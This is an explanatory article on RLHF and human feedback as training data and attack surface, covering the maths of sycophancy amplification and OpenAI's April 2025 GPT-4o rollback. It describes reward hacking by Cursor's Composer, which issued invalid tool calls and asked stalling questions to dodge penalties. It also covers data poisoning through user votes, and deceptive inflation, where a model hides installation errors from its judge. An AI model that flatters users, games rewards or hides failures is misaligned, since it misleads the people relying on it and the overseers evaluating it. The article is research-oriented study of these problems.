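# Human cognition as training data and attack surface for machine learning systems

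## How human judgement enters the training of AI models

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from what people have written and chosen. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing, most of it by people. In post-training, developers use example answers and scores to steer the model towards responses that people find useful. Because much of the material for both stages comes from human judgement, a model can learn common errors of judgement along with knowledge and skill.

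This dependence also creates a security problem. Anyone who can change what people write, how they rate responses or what they click can change the models trained on that data. A model rewarded for human approval may learn to get that approval by swaying the people who give it. People can also now use AI to change other people's beliefs. Work on these problems draws on machine learning, computer security and the psychology of judgement, and it starts from how training uses what people supply.

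### Authors, raters and users

People supply training data in three roles. Authors write the books, web pages and code that a model learns to predict, usually with only readers in mind. Raters, who are usually paid, compare or score a model's outputs. Users of the finished product provide user feedback through their thumbs up, edits and continued use.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, and enforcement began on 2 August 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), including Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It also lists data that experienced professionals created to represent real office work, and conversations from ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, subject to users' privacy settings and opt-outs. Anthropic's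 *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for the model Claude Opus 5, lists crawled web text, "preference data used during reinforcement learning", and chats that users submit through thumbs and feedback buttons or otherwise allow the company to use. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes the company's documentation for the earlier Claude 4 models, which lists data-labelling services and paid contractors.

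These summaries give no proportions, so an outsider cannot tell how many preference comparisons went into a model or how much weight user feedback carried. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which grades such documents, gave both summaries a D+ for usefulness. Some human judgement also enters indirectly, through the output of earlier models. OpenAI used its older models GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to write synthetic training data for GPT-6 Astra, and that data could pass on whatever those models had learned from people.

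Raters and users know different things when they judge a response. Raters follow a developer's instructions and usually have no use for the response. Users need it, but they may click a rating before finding out whether it was right, and the click doesn't explain their judgement.

### A developer that trains on user feedback

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, is an unusually concrete account of training on what users do. It describes how Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates its coding model, Composer, using reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries things and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. A course by Daily Dose of Data Science dates the account to March 2026 and says the signals include whether the user kept a suggested edit and whether they sent a dissatisfied follow-up message.

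Each cycle starts with billions of tokens of interaction between users and the current version. Cursor's software turns the users' reactions into rewards, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The company then tests the new version and releases it if it has not got worse. The cycle takes about five hours. Jackson and colleagues explain that Cursor trains on real interactions because developers normally train coding models in simulated environments, and a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

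In randomised tests on users (A/B tests), the method raised the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the codebase by 2.28% and cut dissatisfied follow-ups by 3.13%. The gains are modest. The measures also closely resemble the signals that the training rewarded, so the results show that training moved those signals but are weaker evidence that the code itself improved.

Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the scoring. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, to avoid the penalty. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it had not written. Cursor closed the first gap by scoring invalid calls as failures and the second by changing the reward.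 Both problems came from the rule that converted users' behaviour into a score, not from the users' judgement.

Users influence the training of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant, less directly. According to *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026), another language model grades each suggested edit to produce the reward, using criteria that the team drew from developers' preferences. After training, A/B tests count how many suggestions users accept and dismiss, and these counts help decide which version ships. In the same report, a change that stopped ignored suggestions from reappearing cut dismissals per user by 22.40%, even though the model stayed the same. Dismissals therefore partly reflect the interface, and training directly on them would penalise the model for interface problems.

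### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train on people's comparisons. An early success with language models was in summarisation. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* (2020) reported that models trained this way wrote better summaries than models ten times larger trained only on examples.

RLHF usually begins with a model that has already had some post-training. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains a pre-trained model on ideal responses written by people or existing models. For any prompt, the resulting model can produce many responses, each with some probability. This distribution is the base policy, which preference training then changes in four steps.

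**Sampling responses.** The model writes two or more responses to each of many prompts. In an experiment in *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), the model wrote four responses to each of 5,120 prompts.

**Collecting preference labels.** A preference label records a prompt, the response a rater preferred and the one they rejected, but not the rater's reason. Hahm and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 in place of raters to rank four responses, then kept the best and the worst as a pair.

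**Fitting a reward model.** A second model, the reward model, learns to give each response a numerical score r. The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two responses y and y′ to the same prompt,

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. If one response scores 3 and the other 2, the gap is 1 and σ(1) = 1 / (1 + 0.368) = 0.73, so the formula predicts that people will prefer the first response 73% of the time. Scores of 103 and 102 would give the same prediction, because only the gap matters. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

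Training reverses this calculation by adjusting the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)). If 73 out of 100 raters prefer one response, the best-fitting gap between the two responses' scores is log(73/27), or about 0.99.

A reward gap measures how consistently people choose one response over another, which can differ from how much better that response is. If 99 out of 100 raters prefer a response because its layout is slightly neater, the best-fitting gap is log(99/1), about 4.6. If only 60 out of 100 prefer a correct proof to a subtly wrong one, the gap is log(60/40), about 0.4. On this scale, the neater layout counts for more than ten times as much as the correct proof, although no rater made that judgement.

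**Optimising the model.** Training now changes the model so that it produces responses with higher scores. Left unchecked, this would push the model towards strange outputs that the reward model happens to overrate, so developers add a penalty for moving away from the base policy. In the form used by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training looks for the policy π that maximises

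average reward − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base).

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log(π/π_base) over the new model's responses, and it is zero when the model has not changed. Hahm and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the model's responses similar to those used to train the reward model, for which the reward model's scores are somewhat reliable.

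β stands for optimisation pressure. A larger β makes the penalty lighter and the push towards high reward stronger. Some of the original papers define β the opposite way. Hahm and colleagues multiply the penalty by β, so a larger β restrains the model more, and their β is 1/β in the convention used here.

The best possible solution to this problem has a simple form:

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z(x),

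where x is the prompt and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Take the two responses with a gap of 1, and suppose the base policy produces each of them half the time. With β = 1 the trained model gives the better-scored response 73% of the time, the same as the share of raters who preferred it. With β = 3 the figure is 95%, and with β = 5 it is over 99%. Strong optimisation turns a majority preference into something close to a fixed habit.

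The formula also implies that a response with zero probability under the base policy stays at zero, however high its reward. Preference training therefore reweights what the model could already produce, most of which came from authors. Algorithms such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) only approximate this ideal solution, by repeatedly sampling responses, scoring them and adjusting the weights a little.

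### Other ways to use the same data

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same paired preferences without a separate reward model. Rearranging the ideal solution above gives the reward as (1/β) × log(π/π_base) plus a constant, which cancels when two responses are compared. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and trains the model directly on the labels.

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) needs only single ratings, such as a thumbs up or a thumbs down, so it suits user feedback. Its loss, the quantity that training minimises, draws on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's theory of choice, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) describes the reference point in KTO as the model's overall drift from the base policy. Training raises the probability of approved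 responses relative to that point and lowers that of disapproved ones.

Best-of-N does not change the model's weights. The system samples N responses from the base policy, scores them with a reward model and returns the highest-scoring one. N, like β in RLHF, controls how far the output can move from the base policy, and the effect can be as large as that of RLHF. If one in ten of the base policy's responses has a feature that the reward model always ranks first, then with N = 16 the feature appears in 81% of the responses that users see.

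Human preferences rarely make up the whole reward. For code and mathematics, developers can often base the reward on unit tests or a proof checker, and Shapira and colleagues point out that a systematic bias in such a reward is best understood as a mistake in specifying the test. Preferences have no such outside standard, and a systematic bias in a reward based on them reflects the people who gave the feedback.

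### Attack surface and threat model

In computer security, a system's attack surface is the set of all points at which an adversary can influence it, and a threat model is a description of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, applied both ideas to machine learning. They argued for examining the entire data pipeline, including the collection of training data, where an attacker who can tamper with the process can make the model behave in chosen ways. The two terms need to be kept separate because, in the paper's example of a network intrusion detector, an insider who can inspect the detector is a much stronger attacker than an eavesdropper who sees only network traffic, although both face the same attack surface.

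The US standards agency, NIST, now uses a similar scheme, which classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge (NIST, 2025). The capabilities listed in Vassilev's presentation of the scheme range from control over the training set to query access, which only lets the attacker send inputs to the model.

User feedback gives people with query access a small amount of control over the training set. In the threat model of Hillel and colleagues, the attacker is an ordinary user who chooses the prompts and votes on the model's responses but cannot write them. Much of the earlier work on poisoning, the deliberate corruption of training data, had assumed an attacker who could supply both the prompt and the response.

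The table shows where along the pipeline human judgement is exposed to bias, exploitation and corruption. Bias can arise without an adversary. Exploitation here means that the model being trained benefits from a weakness in the people or rules that judge it, whether or not anything like intent is involved. Corruption comes from an outsider or a dishonest participant.

| Point in the pipeline | Bias | Exploitation by the model | Corruption by people |
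|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' text | Errors and prejudices common in the writing | None at this point | Pages planted for crawlers to collect |
| Example responses | The writers' own mistakes | None at this point | Bad examples from a dishonest contractor |
| Sampled responses | Raters can choose only among what the model offers | Unwanted traits travel with good quality | Prompts worded to draw out a false response |
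| Preference labels | Errors that many raters share | Convincing wrong responses win comparisons | Deliberately false labels |
| User feedback | A liking for agreement | Behaviour that avoids a bad signal without doing the task | Votes for false or harmful responses |
| Tests before release | Test users share the raters' tastes | Pleasing responses pass | Test users who vote in bad faith |
| Everyday use | Readers trust fluent text too easily | Habits learned from raters work on readers too | Jailbreaks, and use of the model to manipulate others |

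A pre-release test that asks users what they like is unlikely to catch a fault that comes from training on what users like. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model partly because users who had tried it liked it. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal. Three days later OpenAI began withdrawing it because it was sycophantic, meaning that it endorsed users' views even when they were false or unwise.

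The row on sampled responses is less obvious because nobody seems to be judging anything at that stage, but the model under training writes the responses that raters compare, so it affects what can be learned from their labels. Hahm and colleagues combine this with the fact that preference labels don't record raters' reasons. If a model's more helpful responses also tend to promote a certain brand, raters will choose them for their helpfulness, and the labels will favour the brand just as strongly. A reward model trained only on those labels cannot distinguish which of the two the raters wanted.

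## How training amplifies biases that raters share

Developers collect many preference labels so that one rater's mistake has little effect on the reward model. This works when raters err in different directions. When many raters share a bias unrelated to quality, collecting more labels only makes the estimate of that bias more precise, and optimisation can then make the bias stronger in the model than it was in the raters. The best-studied result is sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse a user's stated or implied view even when it is false or unwise.

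### Noise, disagreement and shared bias

Noise is error that varies from rater to rater and has no consistent direction, as when one rater misreads a sentence and another clicks the wrong button. Legitimate disagreement arises when raters want different things, such as a short answer or a detailed one. Shared bias is an error that many raters make in the same direction, such as trusting a wrong answer because it is worded confidently.

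Suppose a user states a false belief, and raters compare a response that corrects the user with one that agrees. The correction is better by 1 point on some quality scale. Each rater perceives that difference with a random error that has a standard deviation of 2 points, so a single rater prefers the correction 69% of the time. The average of 100 raters has a random error of 2/√100 = 0.2 points, so it almost always favours the correction.

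Now suppose that every rater also gives the agreeing response 1.5 extra points because agreement is pleasant to read. The typical rater then scores the correction half a point below the agreeing response.

| Raters averaged | Typical random error | Correction wins, noise only | Correction wins, noise and shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 points | 69% | 40% |
| 25 | 0.4 points | 99% | 11% |
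| 100 | 0.2 points | over 99.9% | under 1% |

When raters share the bias, a single rater still picks the correction 40% of the time because of random error. Averaging over more raters reduces that error but not the bias, so a larger panel is wrong more often than a single rater.

Averaging doesn't remove legitimate disagreement either. If 60% of raters want brief answers and 40% want detailed ones, a bigger sample only makes the estimate of that split more precise. The split gives a reward gap of about 0.4. If the base policy produces both kinds equally often, training with β = 5 makes 88% of responses brief, so the raters who want detail get it only 12% of the time, even though nobody made a mistake. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reviews research that treats such disagreement as information, including a finding by Davani and colleagues that,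 on subjective tasks, models that preserve individual annotators' views can outperform a majority vote.

Preference labels alone are not enough to distinguish a shared taste from a shared bias. A rater who simply likes a warm tone and a rater who prefers a false answer because of its warm tone produce the same label. Checking whether raters agree doesn't help, because raters who share a bias also agree. Finding the bias requires comparing their choices with an outside standard, such as the correct answer to a factual question.

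### Evidence that people reward agreement

Sharma and colleagues (2024), whose work Shapira and colleagues summarise, analysed preference data and found that people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs. The tendency remained after the researchers controlled for truthfulness and other qualities. Without such controls, people might have preferred these responses only because they were better written.

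Experiments on personal advice point the same way. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues studied what they call social sycophancy, meaning excessive affirmation of the user's actions, perspective and self-image, whether or not the model agrees with a factual claim. For example, if a user confesses to having done something wrong and the model replies that they did what was right for them, it both contradicts and flatters the user.

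The researchers ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were at fault. Forum readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all four. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed or criticised the poster's behaviour. In the third experiment, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that had been instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified.

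In the three experiments, participants who received affirming replies felt more strongly that they were in the right, by 2.04, 1.53 and 1.04 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.45, 1.03 and 0.49 points. Yet they rated the affirming replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality and were more inclined to consult the same source again. A rater who reacted this way would label the reply that did more to entrench a quarrel as the better one.

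One of the experiments also varied who participants believed had written the reply. Those who thought it was an AI trusted the reply less than those who thought it was a human, but it affected their judgement of the dispute just as much.

The size of these effects is somewhat uncertain because the study compares approval with disapproval and has no neutral condition. Some of the difference may therefore come from critical replies nudging people towards an apology. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often read neutral replies as affirming. Most of the outcomes are also stated intentions. The closest to actual behaviour was a message that participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, in which 75% apologised or admitted fault after a critical reply, compared with 50% after an affirming one.

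### An untested hypothesis about raters' stress

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that raters' working conditions may be another source of shared bias. They suggest that sustained stress may shift a rater's preferences, perhaps towards responses that offer immediate comfort, and call this a rater state shift. Unlike a bias towards agreement, it could change which response a rater chooses even when the user has expressed no belief.

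Their model adds a state s to the Bradley–Terry formula. The chance that a rater prefers response y to response y′ becomes σ(r(y | s) − r(y′ | s)), and the reward model learns from the average of these chances across the raters' states. In an invented example, suppose rested raters choose a soothing response half the time and strained raters choose it 70% of the time. If strained raters supply 40% of the labels, the soothing response wins 58% of comparisons, and doubling the number of labels doesn't change that rate.

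If raters' states varied independently around a stable norm, their effects would tend to average out. Averaging would not remove a lasting shift in one direction, even if each rater worked alone. Raters on the same contract might also be under strain at the same time, which would correlate their errors and make averaging less effective. With a correlation of 0.1 between any two raters' errors, 100 raters provide about as much information as 9 independent ones.

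Nobody has yet shown that psychological strain among raters biases preference data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no results. Most public evidence of strain among data workers comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and they say there is less direct evidence for preference ranking. They suggest that strain could affect preference labels because workers may move from moderation to ranking for the same contractor, or because the ranking work may itself be distressing. As a sign of this in a model's output, they propose early, intense emotional validation that takes up much of a response before any advice, but they have not shown that it can be measured reliably. A direct test would compare the same rater's choices under different workloads. Public datasets rarely record workload, breaks or earlier exposure to disturbing material,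 so much of the evidence would have to come from developers and their contractors.

### How optimisation turns a leaning into a habit

A trained model's behavior depends on the bias in its labels, what the base policy already does, and how strongly training optimizes for reward. Shapira and colleagues derive the exact relationship from the ideal RLHF solution, which weights each response's base probability by e^(βr).

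Take a prompt in which the user expresses a false belief. Let A be 1 for a response that endorses the belief and 0 for one that corrects it, and let E_base mean the average over the base policy's responses. The trained model's rate of agreement is

E_base[A × e^(βr)] / Z, where Z = E_base[e^(βr)].

Subtracting the base policy's own rate of agreement, E_base[A], gives the change:

change in agreement = Cov_base(A, e^(βr)) / Z.

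The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. It is positive when they tend to be high together. Training therefore increases agreement exactly when, among the responses the base policy would produce, the agreeing ones carry larger weights on average than the correcting ones. Because A is always 0 or 1, the covariance simplifies to

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀),

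where p is the base policy's rate of agreement, m₁ is the average weight of the agreeing responses and m₀ is the average weight of the correcting ones.

Suppose raters prefer an answer that agrees with a false belief over one that corrects it 62% of the time. The best-fitting reward gap is log(62/38), or about 0.5, so let the correction score 0 and the agreeing answer 0.5. The base policy agrees with the false belief 30% of the time, and training uses β = 2.

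- The weight of an agreeing answer is e^(2 × 0.5) = 2.72, and the weight of a correction is e^0 = 1.
- Z is 0.3 × 2.72 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.52.
- The covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (2.72 − 1) = 0.36.
- The change in agreement is 0.36 / 1.52 = 0.24, which takes the model from 30% to 54%.

Optimizing more strongly on the same labels makes the model agree even more often. It agrees 84% of the time with β = 5 and 98% with β = 10, although the raters' preference is still only 62 to 38.

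The factor p(1 − p) explains why training amplifies some false beliefs more than others. It is largest when the base policy is evenly split and close to zero when the policy almost always gives the same answer. If the base policy agrees with a false belief only 2% of the time, the same reward gap and β = 2 raise agreement to just 5%. It is therefore hard to make a model sycophantic on a question that it already answers consistently, whatever the user believes.

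Average rewards can mislead when β is large, because the exponential weight favours extreme scores. In a hypothetical case, every correction scores 0, nine in ten agreeing responses score −0.5, and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 3. Agreeing responses score lower on average, and with β = 0.1 training slightly reduces agreement. With β = 1, the charming responses gain enough weight to raise agreement from 30% to 52%. A developer who tested only a small β would see the model improve and might not expect a larger β to make it worse.

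Rare but decisive comparisons can also favour the truth. Suppose that in nine of ten pairings, raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction 55% of the time, but in the tenth the correction is so clear that they prefer it 99% of the time. The log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer then average about −0.28, so the fitted reward favours correction on average, even though raters usually prefer agreement in nine of the ten pairings.

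Balancing the political or factual content of the prompts would not remove a bias toward agreeing with the user. Raters with this bias may favour a response that tells one user a policy works and a response that tells another user it fails, if each matches what the user already believes. The reward model can then learn to score agreement highly without favouring either side, so a check for partisan slant would not detect the bias.

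### A penalty that cancels the amplification

Shapira and colleagues also work out the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy. It subtracts a penalty λ from the score of any response that endorses a false belief:

λ = (1/β) × log(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that number is negative.

In the example, the penalty is (1/2) × log(2.72) = 0.5. It lowers the agreeing answer's reward from 0.5 to 0, so both kinds of answer have a weight of 1, and the trained model agrees 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7) = 30% of the time, as the base policy did. If the reward already favoured correction, the penalty would be zero and training would still reduce agreement.

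Many policies would keep agreement at or below 30%, and the penalty produces the one closest, in KL divergence, to the result of ordinary RLHF. The penalty doesn't change the relative probabilities among agreeing responses or among correcting ones, so the model keeps whatever else it learned from the raters about clarity or usefulness.

The correction still leaves the model endorsing the falsehood 30% of the time, because it only undoes what preference training added. It also requires a detector for responses that endorse the user's view, which is difficult when the view is implicit or the response endorses it by omission. Training against an imperfect detector can teach a model to exploit the detector's errors.

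Someone must also know which of the users' beliefs are false. Suppose a user is right, the base policy agrees 70% of the time and the reward is neutral. The same penalty of 0.5 would then cut agreement to 46%, so the model would contradict a correct user more than half the time. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns that training against sycophancy can also damage a model's ability to change its answer when it should.

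Shapira and colleagues have not tested their minimal penalty on a trained model. They report that Papadatos and Freedman (2024) reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection with a similar but cruder penalty, which subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward. No one has yet measured whether the minimal penalty preserves more of a model's usefulness than blunter ones do.

### Measuring the tilt in reward models

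Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models actually favour agreement with false beliefs, which the theory does not specify. They took factual questions with known answers and added pressure from a user. In one version, the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. In another, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked if it was sure.

For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 responses, instructing the model to endorse the user's mistake in 64 of them and to correct it in the other 64. They scored the responses with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged the model's answer than when the user suggested a wrong one. Because the correcting responses scored higher on most prompts, an average over the whole test would hide this large minority.

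Next they checked whether the tilt predicts behaviour. They split the prompts by whether agreement or correction had scored higher, and applied best-of-N selection to the responses of an ordinary instruction-following model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. The model was also more sycophantic after RLHF with PPO than before it.

These results support the predicted direction of change more than its exact size. The mathematics assumes that the reward model has unlimited data and capacity and that training reaches the ideal solution, neither of which is true of real systems. The experiment also scored responses from a model instructed to agree or correct, and these may differ from what a base policy would produce without such instructions.

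*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) disputes the view that sycophancy comes from preference data. It tracks three kinds of sycophancy through the stages of training: abandoning a correct answer when the user pushes back, siding with a user who has described their background and beliefs, and protecting the user's self-image in social and moral dilemmas. Preference training only reweights responses that the base policy already produces, so part of the behaviour must come from earlier stages, and the disagreement is only over how much preference training adds.

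Shapira and colleagues also consider two reasons why raters might favour agreement. A rater may choose the kinder response without sharing the user's belief, or may hold the same mistaken belief and choose the response that confirms it. If the second reason matters much, the bias should be worst when people rate answers to their own prompts, because the person with the misconception is then also the rater. They have not tested this conjecture. If it is right, it applies to thumbs-up buttons, since the user who clicks one nearly always wrote the prompt.

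### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure of this kind, the GPT-4o update, involved such buttons. OpenAI began rolling it out to ChatGPT users on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The full rollback began on Monday and took about a day.

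The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including better use of user feedback, memory of earlier conversations and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The company acknowledged that user feedback, such as the clicks it had begun to reward, sometimes favours more agreeable responses.

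Changing the weights on reward signals can reverse the direction of training, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agreeing with a false belief scores 0.5 points lower than correcting it on the primary signal, but 1 point higher on user feedback. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user feedback has the rest, the combined gap is 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.2, and training reduces agreement. If the primary signal's share drops to 60%, the gap becomes 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 1 = +0.1, and training makes the model more sycophantic.

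Good results on OpenAI's standard automated tests before release were misleading, as was the approval of test users. None of the company's pre-release tests tracked sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable results, and later called that the wrong decision.

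OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

The episode fits the theory well, but it is weaker evidence than an experiment would be because OpenAI's explanation doesn't separate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from the effects of memory and the other changes. Still, the episode shows that a developer with access to all the training signals can miss a shift that users notice within two days.

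### Sycophancy in deployed models

GPT-4o was an extreme case of a common tendency. Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models affirmed what users had done or planned to do. They report in their abstract that the models did so "49% more often than humans", but that figure is based on differences in percentage points, not a relative increase.

On 3,027 requests for personal advice, human advisers endorsed the user's action in 39% of the replies that took a clear position. The preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) lists rates between 77% and 94% for individual models, with an average of about 87%, more than twice the human rate.

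The other two tests used harder cases. On 2,000 r/AmITheAsshole posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. The human figure is zero by construction, because the researchers chose only posts with that verdict. In the last test, the models endorsed an average of 47% of 6,560 statements describing deceptive, irresponsible or otherwise harmful acts. In the preprint, the rates for this test range from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3. The headline figure of 49 matches the average of the three results (48, 51 and 47).

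The advice figures leave out replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the user's action, which made up 57 to 86% of each model's replies. When Cheng and colleagues counted explicit endorsements as a share of all replies, two of the 11 models fell below the human rate. The human advisers were professional columnists and writers of popular Reddit comments, who may be blunter than a friend would be. The broad finding holds under several other ways of counting, but the size of the gap depends on these choices.

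Cheng and colleagues tested models between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced the leading ones. Newer evidence suggests models now resist simple factual pressure much better, while social sycophancy persists. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran an older test that checks whether a model mirrors the user's opinion, retracts an answer under pushback or accepts a false premise. Frontier models scored so close to zero that the test could no longer distinguish better methods from worse ones.

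The same work also tested social sycophancy. On ten prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 uncritically accepted the user's framing of a conflict half the time with ordinary reasoning, but never with a more structured form of written reasoning. The structure helped less when models were given each side's account of the same dispute in turn. Three models still told both parties that they were not at fault in 60 to 80% of cases. The samples are too small for precise estimates, but both results concern situations without an answer key, where a developer cannot simply reward the correct response.

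Repeated pushback can also get chatbots to accept obvious falsehoods, such as a flat Earth, according to research from the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M University described in TWiT.tv's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026). The University of Cincinnati says that AI companies have made substantial changes since that study. Some of this work now targets the training reward. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), which studies how tag questions like the one in its title affect 106 models, cites documentation of a post-training reward signal aimed specifically at sycophancy.

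Tests in a fresh conversation may understate the sycophancy regular users encounter. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Calacci, 2025) used two weeks of real interactions from 38 people to compare models with and without knowledge of the user. Profiles summarising what a system remembered about someone produced the largest increases in overly affirmative responses, including a 45% rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more sycophantic even when the added context was synthetic, with a 15% rise for Llama 4 Scout. OpenAI had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases while investigating GPT-4o, but had no evidence at the time that it did so broadly.

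## When a model learns to exploit the people who judge it

Feedback gaming is winning a person's approval by influencing them instead of by doing the task well. A model can do this by agreeing with people, but it could also report a success that never happened or talk a user out of a request it cannot fulfil.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to book a flight, the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see, and the chatbot replies that the flight is booked. The reply could be an honest mistake if the model misread the tool's output. It could be sycophancy if the user had said the booking must have gone through and the model agreed. It is feedback gaming if training made the model report success after failures because such reports got better ratings. It is intentional deception only if the model also represents the booking as failed and aims to make the user believe otherwise.

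These categories overlap, since sycophancy that a model learned from approval is a mild form of feedback gaming. Researchers can rarely tell from a single reply which category applies. Feedback gaming depends on what training rewarded, so they look for it by comparing a model's behaviour before and after training. Feedback gaming differs from the tricks that Cursor's Composer learned, which exploited a scoring rule without changing anyone's mind.

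### Why training could select for influence

The case for expecting feedback gaming rests on three premises:

1. People's feedback depends on their beliefs and mood as well as on the quality of a response.
2. A model's responses can change those beliefs and moods.
3. Training makes a model more likely to give the kinds of response that got better feedback.

If all three are true, training can favour a response because of its effect on the judge, even if the model has no intention to influence anyone. The formula for the ideal RLHF solution includes a response's reward but not the reason for it.

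The experiments by Cheng and colleagues support the premises about feedback and beliefs, because affirming replies earned higher ratings and changed how people saw their quarrels. Even a small, temporary change in belief is enough to influence the feedback if it is present when the person rates the reply.

The claim about training is true almost by definition, provided that the model already produces the influencing response sometimes and that this response receives a higher reward than the honest work the model could do instead. This can happen even if the reward model is accurate on average. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that optimisation can concentrate on the responses whose quality the reward model most overestimates. Experiments must determine whether influence is rewarded more than honest work in a real system, but theory can identify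 when it would be.

### Judges who see only part of the work

A model is most likely to gain from influencing its judge when the judge cannot check the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies this situation, called partial observability. The model acts on the full state of the world, while the judge sees only part of it, forms a belief about the rest and rates what probably happened.

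In the paper's main example, a model has installed a graphics driver and can try to install CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The judge sees only a log. The model can run the installation normally, which logs any error, or add an instruction that hides errors. A hidden failure leaves the same log as not trying. The table uses the rewards from the example, plus a 5-point penalty for hiding a failure. It assumes that a judge who sees nothing about CUDA thinks there is a 20% chance of a hidden failure and an 80% chance that the model didn't try.

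| What happened | Real value | What the log shows about CUDA | Value in the judge's eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation succeeded | 11 | Success | 11 |
| Installation failed, error logged | −4 | Error | −4 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | −9 | Nothing | −1 |
| Model didn't try | 1 | Nothing | −1 |

If the installation succeeds half the time, normal logging is worth (11 − 4)/2 = 3.5 on average, and the judge values it correctly. Hiding errors is worth (11 − 9)/2 = 1, but the judge values it at (11 − 1)/2 = 5. RLHF therefore teaches the model to hide errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the model does better in training by making the judge overestimate its work. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in a way that serves some goal other than the truth, which doesn't require intent.

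More suspicion would fix this case. With a hiding penalty of r, the trick stops helping the model once the judge thinks the chance of a hidden failure is above 5/(5 + r), which is 50% here. But suspicion can cause a different problem. In another example, the model can install NumPy, a Python library. A successful installation leaves no message unless the model turns on a long log, which the judge dislikes. Suppose success earns 5 points and happens 90% of the time, a failure loses 1 point, and the long log loses 1 point when the installation succeeds.

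| Action | Real value | Judge thinks silence means success 50% of the time | Judge thinks silence means success 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install quietly | 4.4 | 2.15 | 3.95 |
| Install with the long log | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
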